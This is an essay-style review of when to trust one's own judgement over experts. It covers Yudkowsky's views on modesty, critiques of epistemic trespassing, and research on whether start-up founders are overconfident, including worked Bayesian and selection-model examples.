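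He also warns against cynicism. A person who looks for bad incentives will find some in every field, so she learns very little by finding them. In his own experience, doctors have been both right and wrong. He once feared that his girlfriend had brain damage while the emergency staff seemed unconcerned, and it turned out to be a migraine. Another time, a dermatologist's cream failed to cure his dandruff, and eight years later he got rid of it with an antifungal shampoo he had read about online. He concludes that he should check what doctors tell him and shouldn't trust himself either.

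But the book mainly emphasizes confidence. Yudkowsky reports that when he advises people in person, about 90% of the time he is telling them to be less underconfident. He uses the argument about incentives to explain why MIRI, which relies on individual donors and doesn't need to publish in journals, might do better than universities at long-term research on AI.

He also suggests that modesty appeals to people because they fear failure, or because they resent anyone who claims more status than they themselves have. He puts this after his other arguments because he thinks it is unfair to psychoanalyse opponents first, and he says that writing some of it left a bad taste in his mouth. Still, readers can use it to explain away anyone who urges caution, the misuse of psychology he had warned about ten years earlier.

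### Experts outside their field

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne examines people who are competent in one field and pass judgement in another. His leading example is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When trials failed to support this, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud. Ballantyne argues that you need both a field's evidence and the skill to interpret it to answer the field's questions reliably. People who know they lack either should become less confident, unless they have a good reason to think the gap doesn't matter in their case.

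One such reason, close to Yudkowsky's, is that bad social conditions may have made the other field's evidence unreliable. Ballantyne accepts this reason in the case of astrology. But he points out that it is easy to call a field unsound and much harder to recognise reliably that it is. He adds that outsiders who make the effort may find that the field's members can explain what the outsiders had misunderstood.

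Another possible reason is that good thinking carries over from one subject to another. This matters more for rationalists, because they teach reasoning as a general skill. The research Ballantyne reviews is discouraging. People who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve one about warfare with the same underlying structure. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street couldn't do similar sums on paper at school. Skills carry over better between similar tasks. When researchers gave historians and school pupils conflicting documents about a battle in the American Revolution, specialists in American history did best, but other historians did better than the pupils.

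General advice such as "consider other explanations" also takes knowledge to apply. John could question the story about Japan's money supply because he knew about the country's regulations and ageing population. Someone who knew only the advice would have had no other explanations to consider.

Yudkowsky could reply that he was choosing between experts, which takes less knowledge than being one. That is true, but he acknowledges that people who trust faith healers over doctors also think they have chosen the right expert. Levy and Varley argue in *Mind the guardrails* that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers recognise, but must also judge well how far to defer and to whom. The economics writer Noah Smith objects in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that Ballantyne never settles who decides which group a question belongs to, and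 neglects the benefits outsiders might bring.

Ballantyne wants people to work across fields. He distinguishes investigating a question from holding a confident opinion about it, and suggests that outsiders work with someone from the other field who can find their mistakes.

### Arguments you can't refute

Some of the strongest doubts about trusting your own reasoning come from inside the community. In *Epistemic learned helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, describes a friend in business who couldn't find employees with the basic skill of believing arguments. The friend said much of the point of CFAR was to find or create people who would believe something once it had been proven to them. Alexander agreed, then decided a few hours later that this was a terrible idea. In the repost of his essay, he says he could easily out-argue the average uneducated person,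 and could make such people believe almost anything if they accepted every argument they couldn't refute.

He had been in their position when he read unorthodox books about ancient history. Different authors traced the story of Noah's flood to the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation and giant waves from a meteor strike. Each theory seemed practically proven, but they couldn't all be true. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and should believe the professors.

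Bayes' theorem shows why this is reasonable:

new odds = old odds × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if it is false)

Suppose you give a strange theory a 1% chance, and then a clever book convinces you that it is true. If such a book would convince you 90% of the time when the theory is true and 80% of the time when it is false, being convinced should multiply the odds by only 1.125. That raises the theory's chance to about 1.1%, however persuasive the book felt.

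Claims that a whole field is broken often rest on clever arguments of this kind, and a few groups around the movement have followed such arguments to extremes. But Alexander's rule suits subjects where you know little and can't check anything. People who applied it everywhere would be unable to notice when their chosen authorities were wrong.

### The outside view and its critics

Taking the *inside view* means judging a case by its own details, such as a founder's plan and the quality of her team, while taking the *outside view* means asking how similar cases turned out. For example, people predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping are more accurate if they consider when they finished in previous years than if they imagine this year's plan in detail.

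Yudkowsky illustrates the value of the outside view with one of his own projects. He wanted to write a lesson that would teach local LessWrong groups to abandon failing projects instead of continuing because of what they had already spent. Salamon told him to find some volunteers and improvise. Yudkowsky spent about two months writing the lesson, much longer than he had expected, and it failed when someone finally tried it. He now hesitates to disagree with her once she has heard his reasons.

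It is hard to choose which cases count as similar. A founder can compare her company with all start-ups, about 90% of which fail by a common estimate, or with the few that grew tenfold in a year. Ben Kuhn argues in *Be less scared of overconfidence* (2022) that people rely too heavily on simple rules such as "most start-ups fail", even when they know a great deal about the case. When he was deciding whether to leave his job at one start-up for another, Wave, he compared the job with the offer using the price investors had paid for shares in each company. The investors had set those prices after a couple of one-hour meetings, whereas he had worked at one company for a year and his partner at the other for nine months.

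Wave's shares later became far more valuable. But Kuhn chose Wave for other reasons, so its success doesn't show that his inside knowledge would have led him to choose it. A reader also complained of survivorship bias, since people whose confident choices went badly are less likely to write essays recommending confidence.

His better argument is that people usually lose more by being underconfident than by being overconfident. Overconfident people try things, fail and get laughed at, while underconfident people miss opportunities that nobody ever sees. Suppose a project costs $1 million and would return $30 million if it succeeded, and its true chance of success is 5%. On average it returns $1.5 million, so it is worth trying if you can afford to lose the money. Someone who overestimates the chance at 10% will make a better decision than someone who trusts a base rate of 2%, because the first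 will try it and the second won't.

However, a calibrated person who put the chance at 5% would also have tried. Kuhn's argument therefore supports taking good long shots but gives no reason to overestimate them. It also depends on failure doing little harm. Kuhn recommends ambitious projects with little downside, warns that most inside views are wrong, and suggests using base rates to find the weak points in a plan.

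### How to tell when you know better

Bayes' theorem also helps an outsider decide when to trust herself. The evidence that persuades her is useful only if people who are wrong would seldom have it. Feeling competent fails this test, because people who do badly often feel competent too. In Kruger and Dunning's study of self-assessment, which Yudkowsky's opening chapter discusses, people in the bottom half thought they had done better than about 60% of participants, and people in the top half thought they had done better than about 70%. A story about bad incentives is also weak evidence by itself, because almost every field has bad incentives.

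It is much better evidence if respected people within the field share the doubt and have made predictions that came true, and if a defender of the usual view has heard the argument and can't find the flaw. In some fields, others can easily check an outsider's solution, so nobody has to trust the outsider's judgement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, says that his own field is full of well-defined problems that even a total outsider can get credit for solving.

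Sometimes a person can act without being confident of success. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression. A small lightbox didn't relieve it, but a trip to sunny Chile did. He found no published study of using much brighter light at home, but he spent about $600 on 130 bright bulbs because even a small chance of success justified the expense. Her symptoms mostly disappeared in the first winter and partly in the second. One patient can't show whether the treatment works for others, and Yudkowsky says he would be moderately surprised if it worked reliably.

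Large, slow judgements are the hardest to check. Someone who overrules the experts once a year has only ten results after a decade, too few to tell skill from luck. A judgement that someone makes at most twice in a lifetime leaves no useful record. Yudkowsky made one of these when he judged that MIRI could do better than universities on a problem that might take decades. People can score themselves on many smaller questions, but Ballantyne's evidence suggests that skill on those may not carry over to a different kind of problem.

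## Why does Silicon Valley reward self-belief?

Founders hear much less about self-doubt than rationalists do. In January 2019 Sam Altman, who had watched thousands of founders, published *How To Be Successful*, a list of thirteen pieces of advice. He was running Y Combinator at the time, which invests in very young start-ups and coaches their founders, and he soon took charge of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The list advises readers to have "almost too much self-belief". He writes that the most successful people he knows believe in themselves "almost to the point of delusion".

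Altman's main argument for self-belief is that most value comes from ideas about the future that other people reject, and people who doubt themselves find such ideas hard to hold. He also thinks self-belief keeps a team going when things go badly and helps with selling, because people sell best what they believe in. But he doesn't recommend delusion. He says he used to avoid criticism and now starts by assuming it is true, then decides whether to act on it. He also tells readers to trust themselves more as they collect evidence that their judgement is good, which is what a calibrated person would do. But a founder may spend ten years on one company, so this evidence comes slowly and depends a lot on luck.

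A survey of the most successful people is also weak evidence about what self-belief does for everyone else. Suppose 1,000 founders stake everything on a bold plan and 3% build huge companies. Another 1,000 founders are cautious, and most build modest companies while 1% build huge ones. Bold founders would then have built three quarters of the huge companies, even if most of the other bold founders went bankrupt. *Cognitive distortions of founders*, a LessWrong discussion, distinguishes between two kinds of bias. Some may help on average, for example when belief in success makes up for being too easily discouraged. Others, such as extrapolating hastily from a few good results, only make both huge successes and severe failures more likely.

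### Founder mode

In September 2024, Y Combinator co-founder Paul Graham wrote an essay about a talk by Airbnb co-founder Brian Chesky. Investors and other advisers often tell the founders of growing companies to hire good people and give them room to do their jobs. Graham reports that in practice this often means hiring "professional fakers" who ruin the company. He thinks founders should stay involved at every level. According to Big Think, his examples include regular meetings with staff several ranks down and the annual retreat Steve Jobs held for the 100 people he considered most important at Apple, whatever their rank.

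Graham (2024), in *The Founder Mode*, says that you should normally assume you are mistaken when everyone around you disagrees with you, but that disagreement over how founders should run their companies is a rare exception. He argues that investors who have never founded a company don't know how to run one, and that senior executives include "some of the most skillful liars in the world".

Graham may be right about some executives, but a founder also needs to consider how often they would object to a good plan. Suppose they object to 90% of bad plans and 60% of good ones because they dislike interference. A founder who thought her plan was equally likely to be good or bad should lower her estimate that it is good from 50% to 40% when they object. She could ignore their objections only if they objected to good and bad plans equally often. Graham cites the experience of many founders, but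 a founder who was wrong could also have felt that everyone was misleading her.

Cantrill (2024), in *Reflections on Founder Mode*, reads Graham's essay sympathetically, as a warning to founders who defer too much to experts or convention. He notes that Graham predicted people would misuse the idea. Karpf, in *Paul Graham and the Cult of the Founder*, reads the essay as praise for mysterious qualities that supposedly raise founders above everyone else. Skift (2024) pointed out that the essay leaves out cases such as founders whose companies stalled because they couldn't give up control, and managers who took over and did better. Chesky still recommends the approach. Fortune (2026) reports that he told CNBC in August 2026 that the companies that benefit most from AI will be those that embrace transformation, and that "you might call it founder mode".

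### Confident people look competent

People often have to judge someone's ability before seeing any results, and they use confidence as a clue. *A status-enhancement account of overconfidence* (Anderson et al., 2012) tested in six studies whether people who overestimate their ability relative to others gain status as a result. In one, 242 business students marked which historical names, events and books they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Students who claimed to recognise more of the invented items ended the term with higher status in their project teams. Their teammates thought they were very capable and didn't see them as overconfident.

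Anderson and colleagues also found the effect in an experiment where they raised people's confidence, which is evidence against the possibility that some other trait, such as being outgoing, causes both the false claims and the status. In a further study, overconfident people appeared competent because they spoke more often, sounded sure and seemed relaxed, much as truly competent people do. In the last two studies, wanting status made people more overconfident. A place where ambitious people compete for attention might therefore produce overconfidence as well as reward it.

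Confidence is a reasonable clue when it goes with ability, but sometimes it doesn't. The psychologists who had football fans forecast games twice also gave 381 baseball fans short tests in forecasting baseball games, solving visual puzzles and guessing people's weights from photographs. The correlation between expected and actual scores was only 0.08 for the baseball forecasts and −0.03 for the weights. Choosing the forecaster who expected to do best would have worked about as well as choosing one at random. Judging whether an untested company will succeed seems closer to forecasting a game than to solving a puzzle, because the founder can't check the answer as she goes.

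The students in these teams had little money at stake and mostly had no track records to compare. An investor can ask for sales figures, call former colleagues and compare hundreds of founders. These checks should weaken the effect of confidence, especially once a company has customers. They help least at the beginning, when a start-up may have only two people and a set of slides.

### Why investors can afford founders who are wrong

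Altman advises readers to look for bets that lose the stake if they fail and make 100 times the stake if they work. Such a bet makes money on average if its chance of success exceeds about 1%. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into each of 100 start-ups, and each has a 2% chance of success. On average, two succeed and make a profit of $200 million, the other 98 lose $98 million, and the investor gains $102 million. If every founder had put her own chance at 50%, they would all have greatly overestimated it, but the investor would still have doubled the money.

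If the 100 companies succeed or fail independently, the investor has about an 87% chance of at least one success, while each founder has only a 2% chance. A founder who knew this might sensibly keep her salaried job, even if the average payoff from founding a company looked good, because she can't found 100 companies at once. One who believes her chance is 50% will take the risk and will probably be slower to give up. Investors may therefore benefit when founders overestimate their chances, even if most of the founders end up worse off. Altman complains that people who have worked for a long time at Google or Facebook find it hard to leave a comfortable life, though some of them may be staying because they have estimated the odds correctly.

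Overconfidence can also hurt the investor, because an overconfident founder may pick a poor plan or stick to it for too long. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Loving Community, Hating Coworking, and the Hunt for Talent*, Altman describes betting on people and trusting them to drift towards the right ideas over time. That approach requires founders who believe they will eventually succeed but can admit that their current product won't. It also makes the founder's character more important to the decision, and a confident manner can mislead an investor about character more easily than about sales figures.

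There is little direct evidence that investors prefer overconfident founders, and they could profit from such founders without preferring them. Y Combinator has told founders that getting things done takes focus, personal connections and self-belief, but this advice doesn't show how it chooses founders. Studies of pitches mostly measure passion or warmth. In 2009 Chen, Yao and Kotha found that venture capitalists' decisions depended on how well prepared entrepreneurs seemed, and that passion made no clear difference. Hu and Ma, in *Persuading Investors*, used software to analyse videos of start-up pitches and found that passionate, warm ones were more likely to win funding. Among funded start-ups, those with such pitches later did worse, which suggests that investors had given too much weight to delivery. But a founder can be warm without being overconfident, so this is only indirect evidence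 about self-belief.

### Optimism without irrationality

Founders could also be too optimistic on average even if nobody rewarded confidence. Suppose a founder is choosing between two business plans that each have a 30% chance of success. She thinks one has a 20% chance and the other 40%. Her estimates are right on average, but she will choose the plan she rates at 40%, so she will be too optimistic about the business she starts.

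*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows that people who reason correctly from different starting beliefs tend to be overoptimistic about their own choices, even if they have no need to feel superior. People pick the action they think is most likely to succeed, so they are more likely to pick one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. They also tend to expect to outperform others, because they rate the actions others chose less highly than their own.

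The same thing happens when people decide whether to start a company at all. Suppose the true values of people's ideas follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each person sees only an estimate:

estimate = true value + error

The errors follow the same distribution as the true values and are independent of them. Nobody is biased, since the average error is zero. People start a company only if their estimate is above 1, which about 24% of them do. The estimates have a standard deviation of √2, so the average estimate among those who enter is

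√2 × φ(1/√2) ÷ [1 − Φ(1/√2)] ≈ 1.83

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the share of the curve below that point. True values and errors vary equally, so on average half of a high estimate is real value and half is luck. The entrants therefore expect 1.83 and get 0.92. About 88% of them have overestimated their idea.

If starting a company costs 1 on the same scale, entrants expect an average profit of 0.83 but lose 0.08 on average. People who stay out underestimate their ideas by 0.29 on average. A researcher who questioned only founders would therefore find widespread overestimation, even though the population as a whole does not overestimate on average.

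The gap between what entrants expect and what they get grows when ideas are harder to judge. If the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, they expect 2.47 on average and get 0.49. So a field of unfamiliar technologies could have more disappointed founders than the restaurant trade, even if both attract equally modest people.

Taking the estimates at face value looks like a mistake, and entrants in this example could avoid it. Someone who knew how noisy the estimates were would halve hers before deciding, and enter only if the original estimate was above 2. About 8% of people would then enter, and they would get what they expected, 1.32 on average. Van den Steen's agents don't make this correction because each regards her own starting beliefs as right and other people's as mistaken. Whether that is rational is close to the question Yudkowsky and the defenders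 of modesty disagree about. Someone who thinks disagreement is evidence of her own error would call these agents overconfident from the start.

Selection can also affect how people explain results. In *Skill or Luck?*, Van den Steen shows that agents with different starting beliefs tend to attribute their successes to skill and their failures to bad luck more than an outsider would. If a founder gave her plan an 80% chance and it fails, she will naturally blame bad luck, while an observer who gave it 20% will think the plan was bad. Both can reason correctly from their earlier beliefs, but the founder will learn less from the failure.

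His later paper, *Overconfidence by Bayesian Rational Agents*, derives overprecision in a similar way. Suppose a founder has two independent estimates of demand for her product, one from her own interviews and one from a market report. The interviews have a typical error of 2 units and the report has a typical error of 1, but she believes the reverse, so she gives the interviews 80% of the weight. She thinks the combined estimate has a typical error of about 0.9, but it is really about 1.6, so the ranges she is 90% sure of will contain the true figure only about 64% of the time. She overrates the interviews as much as she underrates the report, but the two mistakes don't cancel out because she gives the interviews more weight.

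Experience doesn't always correct these mistakes. *Rationally Misplaced Confidence* (Lemoine, 2018) models people who learn about their ability from results and work harder when they feel more confident. If they believe effort makes results more reliable, confident people learn a lot from their failures, quickly lose their overconfidence and end up underconfident on average. Confident people learn little from failure and stay overconfident if they believe effort exposes them more to chance. Founders who put all their effort into one big gamble seem closer to the second case, but Lemoine's result is a theorem about idealised learners, and the paper has no data on founders.

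If selection alone explains why founders overrate the companies they chose, they should be no more overconfident than other people about unrelated questions, such as the length of the Nile, whereas founders with an overconfident character should be overconfident about those too. Studies of founders' forecasts about their own businesses can't separate the two explanations unless they also test founders on something they didn't choose.

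### Can anyone select for overconfidence?

If investors or peers favour overconfident people, this will fill Silicon Valley with them only if overconfidence on one occasion predicts overconfidence on others. Between the baseball fans' three tests, the average correlation was only 0.12 for overestimation and 0.10 for overplacement. If an investor picked people one standard deviation above average in overestimation on one test, they would be only about 0.12 standard deviations above average on another.

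How much people overrated themselves depended much more on the task than on the person. On the puzzles, people on average expected to score 4.2 out of 10 and scored 4.4. When guessing weights, the same people expected 5.4 and scored 1.9. Ten months later, 138 of them took the tests again, and the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.17 to 0.46. So people were somewhat consistent on the same test, but someone who overrates her skill at guessing weights may judge her skill at puzzles quite well.

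Overprecision looked much more stable, with an average correlation of 0.68 across the tests. However, it was measured by asking people how widely everyone's scores would vary, then subtracting their estimate from the true spread. The true spread is the same for everybody, so the correlation shows only that some people consistently estimate narrower spreads than others. On average, participants were too unsure. The result may partly reflect how people like to set sliders on a screen, and estimating the spread of scores is very different from being too sure that a company will succeed.

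The "core overconfidence" that Lawson, Larrick and Soll reported would make selection for overconfidence more effective than these correlations suggest. Confidence is also more stable than overconfidence. Over a week, the scores the football fans expected correlated at 0.46, while the amounts by which they overestimated them correlated at 0.29. Investors can see how confident a founder is but not how far her confidence exceeds her accuracy, so they may be choosing people who usually sound sure, including some whose confidence is justified.

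Van den Steen's mechanism would work even if no such trait existed. Someone who is sensible about everything else may be wildly optimistic about one idea, and become a founder because of that optimism.

### Bold action at low odds

Julia Galef, one of CFAR's founders, thinks people can have the benefits of confidence without the false beliefs. In her 2021 book *The Scout Mindset*, she separates *epistemic confidence*, how sure you are about what is true, from *social confidence*, how self-assured you are around other people. A socially confident founder speaks calmly, has a clear plan and doesn't apologise for being there, and she can do all this while saying that her company will probably fail.

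Anderson's study of how overconfident people behave partly supports her view, because talking often and seeming relaxed don't require any particular belief about the odds. But the overconfident people in it did these things naturally, and the study didn't test whether someone could keep acting that way while telling everyone that failure was likely.

Galef's best-known examples are Jeff Bezos, who founded Amazon, and Elon Musk. Bezos gave Amazon about a 30% chance of succeeding and told early investors that they would probably lose their money. He still raised about $1 million. This shows that a founder can state low odds and still get funding, although his parents were among the first to invest, and the odds presumably deterred them less because they knew him so well.

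Bezos's 30% estimate also doesn't show that he was well calibrated. He later explained that only about 10% of start-ups succeed, so he was giving himself three times the normal odds. He may have had good reasons, and Amazon's success is consistent with his estimate, but it would be consistent with 10% or 90% too. A founder who honestly says 30% can still be badly overestimating her chances.

Musk has said that he gave SpaceX and Tesla each about a 10% chance of succeeding. The widely quoted versions come from interviews he gave years later, when both companies had survived, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast written down at the start. But Altman, who toured the SpaceX factory with Musk, remembers the "look of absolute certainty" on his face as he talked about sending large rockets to Mars.

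Both accounts could be accurate. Musk may have doubted early on that the company would survive and become surer later, or his expression may have shown social confidence, which Altman took for certainty about the facts. Musk can also be realistic about whether a company will survive and unrealistic about dates. In 2017 he presented a schedule, which he called aspirational, for landing cargo ships on Mars in 2022, but none landed that year.

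These cases refute the claim that founders *must* deceive themselves to succeed, since one honest founder who succeeded would be enough to disprove it. But they can't show that honesty works as well as overconfidence, because Galef, like Altman, takes her examples from people who succeeded. Neither account includes founders who told investors they would probably fail and then couldn't raise money.

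Galef is right that a founder who could withstand a loss can decide to take a good bet without overestimating its odds, as with Kuhn's long shots. But many people find it difficult to stay motivated for years while working on something they expect to fail. *Cognitive distortions of founders* suggests holding regular meetings to assess the risks as rationally as possible, and banning any expression of doubt outside them. This might protect morale, but it would also silence an employee who noticed a serious problem the day after a meeting.

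Competition may be a greater obstacle to candor than motivation. Suppose most founders tell investors they have a 90% chance of success when the true figure is 30%, and investors learn to divide every claim by three. Investors will then conclude that a founder who honestly says 30% has a 10% chance. She can avoid this discount only if they can tell that she is more candid than the others, for example from a record of her earlier forecasts. Otherwise she has a reason to exaggerate even if she knows the odds, and an observer who took her pitch as her real opinion would mistake a sales tactic for overconfidence.

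## Are founders overconfident, and does it help them?

Founders tend to overestimate how well their own companies will do. The evidence that they are more overconfident than other people in business is weaker, and researchers have tested very few founders from Silicon Valley. Overconfidence has both benefits and harms. For example, it may keep a company alive but leave its founder worse off.

### The odds founders give themselves

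Founders have less reason to exaggerate to a researcher than to an investor. *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success* (Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg, 1988) analysed a survey of 2,994 Americans who had recently become small-business owners. About two thirds had started the business themselves, and most of the rest had bought it. The median owner worked at least 60 hours a week, and about half had invested $20,000 or more, so they had good reason to think hard about their chances.

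On average, the owners put their own chance of success at 8.1 out of 10, and a third said 10 out of 10. They put the chance for "any business like yours" at only 5.9. Most (68%) thought their own business had better odds than similar ones, and 5% thought it had worse odds.

Earlier studies had found that at least half of businesses close or change hands within five years. It is hard to tell from this exactly how wrong the owners were, because they decided for themselves what counted as success, and someone who sells a thriving shop has succeeded even though the shop changed hands. The median owner had also already been in business for a year. If 80% of new businesses survive their first year and 50% survive five, those that survive the first have a 62.5% chance of reaching the fifth. That justifies some extra optimism, but not 81%. Some owners may not have meant their answers literally, since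 11% of them rated the chances of any business like theirs at 10 out of 10.

The answers look worse when compared with the owners' preparation. Earlier research had linked success to characteristics such as education, relevant experience and starting capital. Nine such characteristics together explained only about 1% of the variation in the odds owners gave themselves. Cooper and colleagues concluded that poorly prepared owners were just as optimistic as well-prepared ones. Whatever the owners meant by success, the poorly prepared ones should have given lower odds, unless they had advantages that the nine characteristics missed.

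Cooper and colleagues suggest that people become more confident in a choice once they have made it, as other researchers have seen among voters and people betting on horses. Another possible reason is the selection Van den Steen describes, in which people who are already optimistic about a business are more likely to start it. A founder should become more optimistic after committing to the business if the first explanation is right, but should have been just as optimistic beforehand if selection explains everything. A survey of people who have already committed can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure their earlier optimism.

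### Betting on being better than others

People risk nothing by telling a researcher that their business is better than others. Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had people bet money on doing better than others. In each round, players simultaneously decided whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The top-ranked entrants shared $50, and every other entrant lost $10. With room for four winners, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the five losers would lose the same $50 that the winners shared. A tenth entrant would push the group into loss. Chance determined the ranking in some rounds, and players' scores on a test of skill determined it in others.

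More people entered when skill decided the ranking. The effect was strongest among players who had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter. They seem to have forgotten that everyone else had volunteered for the same reason, a mistake that Camerer and Lovallo call reference group neglect. A talented programmer who starts a software company could make the same mistake by comparing herself with programmers in general, when most of her rivals will be talented programmers who also thought they could win.

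But Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes a 2007 experiment in which Moore and colleagues varied how hard an industry looked. Too many people entered only when it looked easy to compete in, and too few entered when it looked hard, as Moore and Healy's model predicts. Nearly half of the owners in Cooper's survey were in retail, which may look easier than it is. Their belief that they would beat similar businesses is therefore weak evidence about founders in industries that look hard, such as rocketry.

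A high failure rate doesn't prove overconfidence. In *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure*, Hogarth and Karelaia (2012) showed mathematically that imperfect judgement alone will lead too many people to start businesses, even if every potential founder is underconfident.

### Ninety-two Austrian founders

In *Differences between entrepreneurs and managers in large organizations* (1997), the best-known comparison of founders with managers, Busenitz and Barney found that 124 American entrepreneurs were more overconfident on a quiz than managers in large organisations. The entrepreneurs were also more inclined to generalise from a few cases. However, the quiz had only a few questions, all moderately or very hard, and the difficulty of questions strongly affects how overconfident people look.

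In *“Yes, we know!” (Over)confidence in general knowledge among Austrian entrepreneurs*, Ilieva, Brudermann and Drakulevski (2018) recruited 92 people who had started a business or were preparing to, mostly through start-up incubators and similar networks. Each participant answered 18 general-knowledge questions with three possible answers and rated their confidence in each answer from 33% (a guess) to 100%. The researchers then sorted the questions into three groups of six by how many participants answered them correctly.

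| Questions | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.2% | 81.0% | −7.8 |
| Medium | 48.9% | 49.5% | −0.6 |
| Hard | 69.1% | 19.8% | +49.2 |
| All | 63.7% | 50.1% | +13.6 |

Overall, 84% of the founders were more confident than they were accurate. When they said they were completely sure, they were right only 72% of the time. But almost all of the excess confidence came from the six hard questions. On the other twelve, the founders were underconfident by about four points on average.

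Psychologists call this pattern the *hard–easy effect*. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and less overconfident, or underconfident, on easy ones. Of the 92 founders, 90 were more overconfident on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

The founders got 20% of the hard questions right, while random guessing would have got 33%. They were nearly as confident in these answers as in their answers to the easy questions, and much more confident than on the medium questions, where they seem to have known they were guessing. So most of the hard questions had a tempting wrong answer. A founder could easily face a business question like that, but we can't infer from the 49-point gap how often this would happen.

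Sorting the questions into easy and hard by the founders' own answers also creates some of the effect. Suppose everyone taking a ten-question quiz has the same information and is 70% sure of every answer. That information leads them all to the right answer on seven questions and the wrong answer on three, so everyone is perfectly calibrated overall. A researcher who then labels the seven questions "easy" and the three "hard" will find everyone underconfident by 30 points on the easy ones and overconfident by 70 points on the hard ones.

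Although sorting can't produce the overall gap of 13.6 points, the choice of questions can. Ilieva and colleagues wanted equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, and took 16 of the 18 from an existing test. The same founders would have looked better calibrated on a quiz with fewer misleading questions. The quiz also wasn't given to Austrians who weren't founders, so the results can't show whether founders are worse calibrated than other people.

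Comparisons among the founders avoid this problem because they all answered the same questions. Sole founders were overconfident by 17.8 points, compared with 10.6 for those with a co-founder. A partner might correct a founder's mistakes, or overconfident people might prefer to work alone. But about five of the seven points of difference arose because sole founders knew fewer answers, and only two because they were more confident. This was also the only clear difference among the seven characteristics tested, and with seven independent tests there is about a 30% chance that at least one will look significant by luck.

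Founders with outside investors were no more overconfident than those without, which doesn't support the idea that investors choose overconfident people. Repeat founders were more confident in their answers than first-time founders (69% versus 62%) but not significantly more accurate.

### Wrong without being irrational

Psychologists often treat poor calibration as a sign of irrationality, but the philosopher Kevin Dorst disputes this in *Being Rational and Being Wrong* (2023). He distinguishes how confident people are, how often they are right, and how confident their evidence entitles them to be. A quiz measures only the first two. Researchers who conclude from a quiz that people are irrational have to assume that the share of right answers is a good guide to how much confidence the evidence supports, and Dorst argues that it often isn't.

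One of his examples is an urn of 60 coins with two heads and 40 coins with two tails. Someone draws a coin without showing it to you and will toss it ten times. You should be 60% sure of heads on each toss. But either all ten tosses will land heads or none will, so you are certain to be badly calibrated, however rational you are.

A founder's forecasts can also fail together. She might make ten predictions about sales, hiring and funding that all depend on whether customers want her product. If they don't, all ten may be wrong, and her record will look terrible even if her confidence was reasonable. One company is therefore much weaker evidence about a founder's calibration than the number of her predictions suggests.

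Dorst also points out that people will always look overconfident on the answers they got wrong, because nobody gives a wrong answer with zero confidence. This makes the sorted Austrian questions hard to interpret. He thinks researchers should first work out how far rational people would depart from perfect calibration on a particular test, then check whether real people depart further.

None of this shows that founders are rational. Dorst accepts that calibration scores are a good guide to how wrong someone's judgements were and how to improve them. An investor or employee who relies on a founder's wrong forecast loses just as much whether the founder was vain or misled by good evidence. The difference matters more when judging whether self-belief corrupts people's reasoning. Whether the founder had a chance to learn also matters, because misleading evidence is a reasonable excuse for one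 wrong forecast but a poor one for repeating the error every month.

### Forecasting their own sales

Yang, Gaulin and Seegert (2022), in *Why is Entrepreneurial Overconfidence (So) Persistent?*, tested founders who had plenty of chances to learn. They followed nearly 1,000 firms in Utah for about a year and asked the founders to forecast their revenue growth for the following month. These forecasts are better evidence than answers to trivia questions because they concern the founders' own businesses and can be checked within weeks.

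Founders who received no help from the researchers overestimated their next month's growth by 5% on average. The ranges they were 80% sure would contain the true figure were 21 percentage points too narrow. For example, a founder whose range should have covered 50 points, from a 20% fall to a 30% rise, would have given one that covered only 29.

Experience made little difference. Among firms at least seven years old, the median overestimate was still 4% a month. Selection can explain why people overrate an idea before they start a company, but it doesn't as easily explain why these founders still overestimated after years of seeing their own sales.

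Founders may be overconfident partly because they forget their mistakes. When Yang and colleagues asked them how far off their earlier forecasts had been, the median answer was zero, and those who remembered smaller errors were more overconfident. The researchers therefore showed a randomly chosen group their actual errors every month, but this didn't make them less overconfident. Within this group, founders who blamed outside causes for their misses tended to overestimate more. There was no such link among founders who got no reminders.

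Another group had to write down theories about their business and then test them. Founders who put more effort into the tests overestimated less afterwards. Those who put more effort into the theories became less overprecise but overestimated more, perhaps because the exercise encouraged them to think about what they believed that others didn't.

Founders look worse than managers on overestimation, since large firms in another survey did not overestimate their sales growth on average. But founders look no worse on overprecision, since the finance chiefs of major corporations in an earlier study gave ranges that were 27.7 points too narrow. The comparison is also complicated because the founders lived in a state whose residents are unusually optimistic in opinion polls, and made their forecasts during the Covid-19 pandemic, when sales were harder to predict than usual.

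### Do founders have a different personality?

Two large studies have looked at founders' personalities, though neither measured how accurate the founders' judgments were. *The impact of founder personalities on startup success* (McCarthy, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used software to infer founders' traits from their Twitter profiles and matched them with records of 21,187 companies. Founders seemed more adventurous, less modest and more energetic than employees. From the inferred traits alone, a program correctly identified 77% of the founders and 88% of the employees.

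Low modesty here mainly means liking to be the centre of attention, which is not the same as overconfidence, since a founder can enjoy attention and still judge her odds well. Founders also use Twitter to promote their companies, so some of their apparent immodesty may come from the job. McCarthy and colleagues assume that personality is stable in adulthood and therefore affects success, not the reverse. But even if personality is stable, what people post may change when they have something to sell.

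The researchers also found six types of founder, including one whose members scored high on humility. Larger teams that mixed types were more likely to succeed. A company counted as successful if it had been bought, had bought another company, or had gone public. The sample probably contains too few failed companies, because they may have deleted their profiles from the database.

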